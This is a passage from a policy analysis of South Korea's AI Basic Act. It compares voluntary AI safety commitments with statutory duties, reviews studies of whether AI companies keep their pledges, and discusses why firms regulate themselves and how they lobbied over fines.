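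The main benefit of certification is an advantage in public procurement. Lawmakers could go further and presume that certified systems comply with Article 34, which would reward companies for getting an outside check. But the certifier would then have to be very strict, because companies would in effect be paying it for protection from the regulator.

### Promise and statute compared

The table sets four voluntary arrangements beside the closest binding duties.

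| Promise or duty | Date | What it covers | Outside check | Publication | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Signatories' most advanced models | Outside evaluations, as appropriate | Safety framework | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's agreement with AISI | June 2026 | Test methods and benchmarks | Joint tests planned | Results, unless the company refuses | No penalty announced |
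| Article 32 | January 2026 | High-performance AI | Developer files results with MSIT | Not required | Corrective order, then a fine |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | May 2024 | Signatories' AI in general, including labels | Outside evaluations, where appropriate | Not required | No legal penalty |
| Article 31 (output labels) | January 2026 | All generative AI provided to users | MSIT can investigate | The label itself | Corrective order, then a fine |
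| Naver's second framework | July 2026 | Naver's AI services | Advice from outside experts | Framework and regular reports | No legal penalty |
| Article 34 | January 2026 | High-impact AI | MSIT can investigate | Main measures and a contact | Corrective order, then a fine |

The law's clear advantages over voluntary partnerships are that it binds companies that would never sign a pledge and that MSIT can order them to comply. The difference in penalties is small for now, given the low maximum fine and the grace period.

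For the most capable models, the voluntary documents call for more public disclosure than the Act does. Under Article 32, a developer sends its safety results to the ministry, and the public may never see them. A signatory of the Seoul commitments is expected to publish its framework, so outsiders can at least criticise it.

### Do AI companies keep their promises?

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments were openly an interim measure before binding rules.

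Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

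Companies did best on promises that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies gave no evidence of protecting their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

The study's average for weight protection is 17 per cent in the summary but 22.9 per cent in the results. The lower figure matches the individual companies' scores. Three companies met two of the three criteria and two others can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

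The score of 92 per cent for watermarks and similar marks is inflated, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still high. This suggests that Korea's labelling duty requires something many large companies were already willing to do.

The study probably understates how well the companies kept their commitments, because they had not promised to publish evidence for most of them. A company might guard its model weights closely and publish nothing about it. The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since some would have done the same work anyway.

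Some companies have departed more clearly from their own documents. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The final version of that framework also left out specific danger thresholds that were in the draft.

Companies can also revise a promise whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision can be a strength, because a law that fixed every test in 2023 would be badly out of date. But outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to see whether a promise has weakened.

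California has dealt with this problem by making companies' own promises enforceable. Large developers of frontier AI must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Korea's Act has no such rule. If it did, Naver could still have rewritten its framework, but the law would have required the company to follow whichever version was in force.

### Why would a company regulate itself?

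One explanation is that a company joins a voluntary partnership to avoid a stricter law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett developed this theory in a 2000 article. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if companies improve enough by themselves, the public may decide not to pursue one. The economists found that American companies reduced toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which made regulation more likely. They also showed that companies and the public can both gain, because they avoid spending time and money on a political fight.

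Suppose a law would cost a company KRW 1 billion and a voluntary programme costs KRW 300 million. The company thinks the law has an 80 per cent chance of passing without the programme and a 40 per cent chance with it. Its expected costs, in millions of won, are:

no programme: 0.8 × 1,000 = 800

programme: 300 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 700

The programme pays for itself even if none of the work helps the company comply later. If it had no effect on lawmakers, it would raise the expected cost to 1,100. But suppose the company could count all of the work towards compliance if the law passed:

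reusable programme: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 300 = 860

That is KRW 60 million more than doing nothing, a modest price for a head start. A company should therefore choose work it can reuse if it expects the law, or work that impresses lawmakers if it wants to prevent one.

If Korean companies did voluntary work mainly to prevent regulation, they should do more of it when a bill advances and less once the threat has passed. They should also mention it when they ask for exemptions, and officials should give it as a reason for agreeing. The timing only weakly supports this. KT published its first report on responsible AI two months before the Act passed, which would fit either trying to prevent regulation or preparing for it. But Kakao released its guard models and Naver expanded its framework after the Act had passed, too late to prevent it. They could still have hoped to influence the decree, the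 fines or later amendments, so their lobbying is better evidence of their motives than the timing.

### Who has used self-regulation as an argument?

While the decree was still in draft, ITIF made the clearest case for replacing binding duties with voluntary standards. It wanted the National Assembly to remove the disclosure duties in Article 31 and have ministries promote voluntary standards such as C2PA. It also wanted education about AI and narrower laws on harms such as online harassment. It argued that labels are technically fragile and give people a false sense of security. This criticism is fair, but C2PA records are fragile too. The Assembly kept the disclosure duties.

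Companies got the grace period on fines by arguing that they were not ready to comply, rather than that their own safeguards made fines unnecessary. In the Stimson Center's paper on the Act, Lee cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance in which 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups felt unprepared to comply. At least one lawmaker had proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. Lee explains the grace period as a response to the calls for more time and to the delays in Europe.

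The Federation of Korean Industries came closer to proposing that voluntary measures replace binding duties when it asked to exempt AI shared within a corporate group, because a group would qualify through its own controls. This could work if the requirements for those controls were public and MSIT could check them, but not if each group judged its own controls.

The next test may come from the broadcasting and communications regulator. Kakao presented its guard models to the regulator's council in August. If the regulator decides that such tools make a new user protection law unnecessary, the tools will have replaced a binding duty. The council's chair would prefer a law based on what the tools can do, in which case Kakao will have anticipated the law.

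MSIT faces a similar choice about fines in January 2027. Extending the grace period because its own detailed notices are still unfinished would only be another delay. Exempting companies from fines if they hold a certificate or have signed a safety agreement would be the first clear case of voluntary arrangements replacing binding duties. Job applicants and other affected persons would have good reason to object, because they are not parties to these agreements and could not enforce them.
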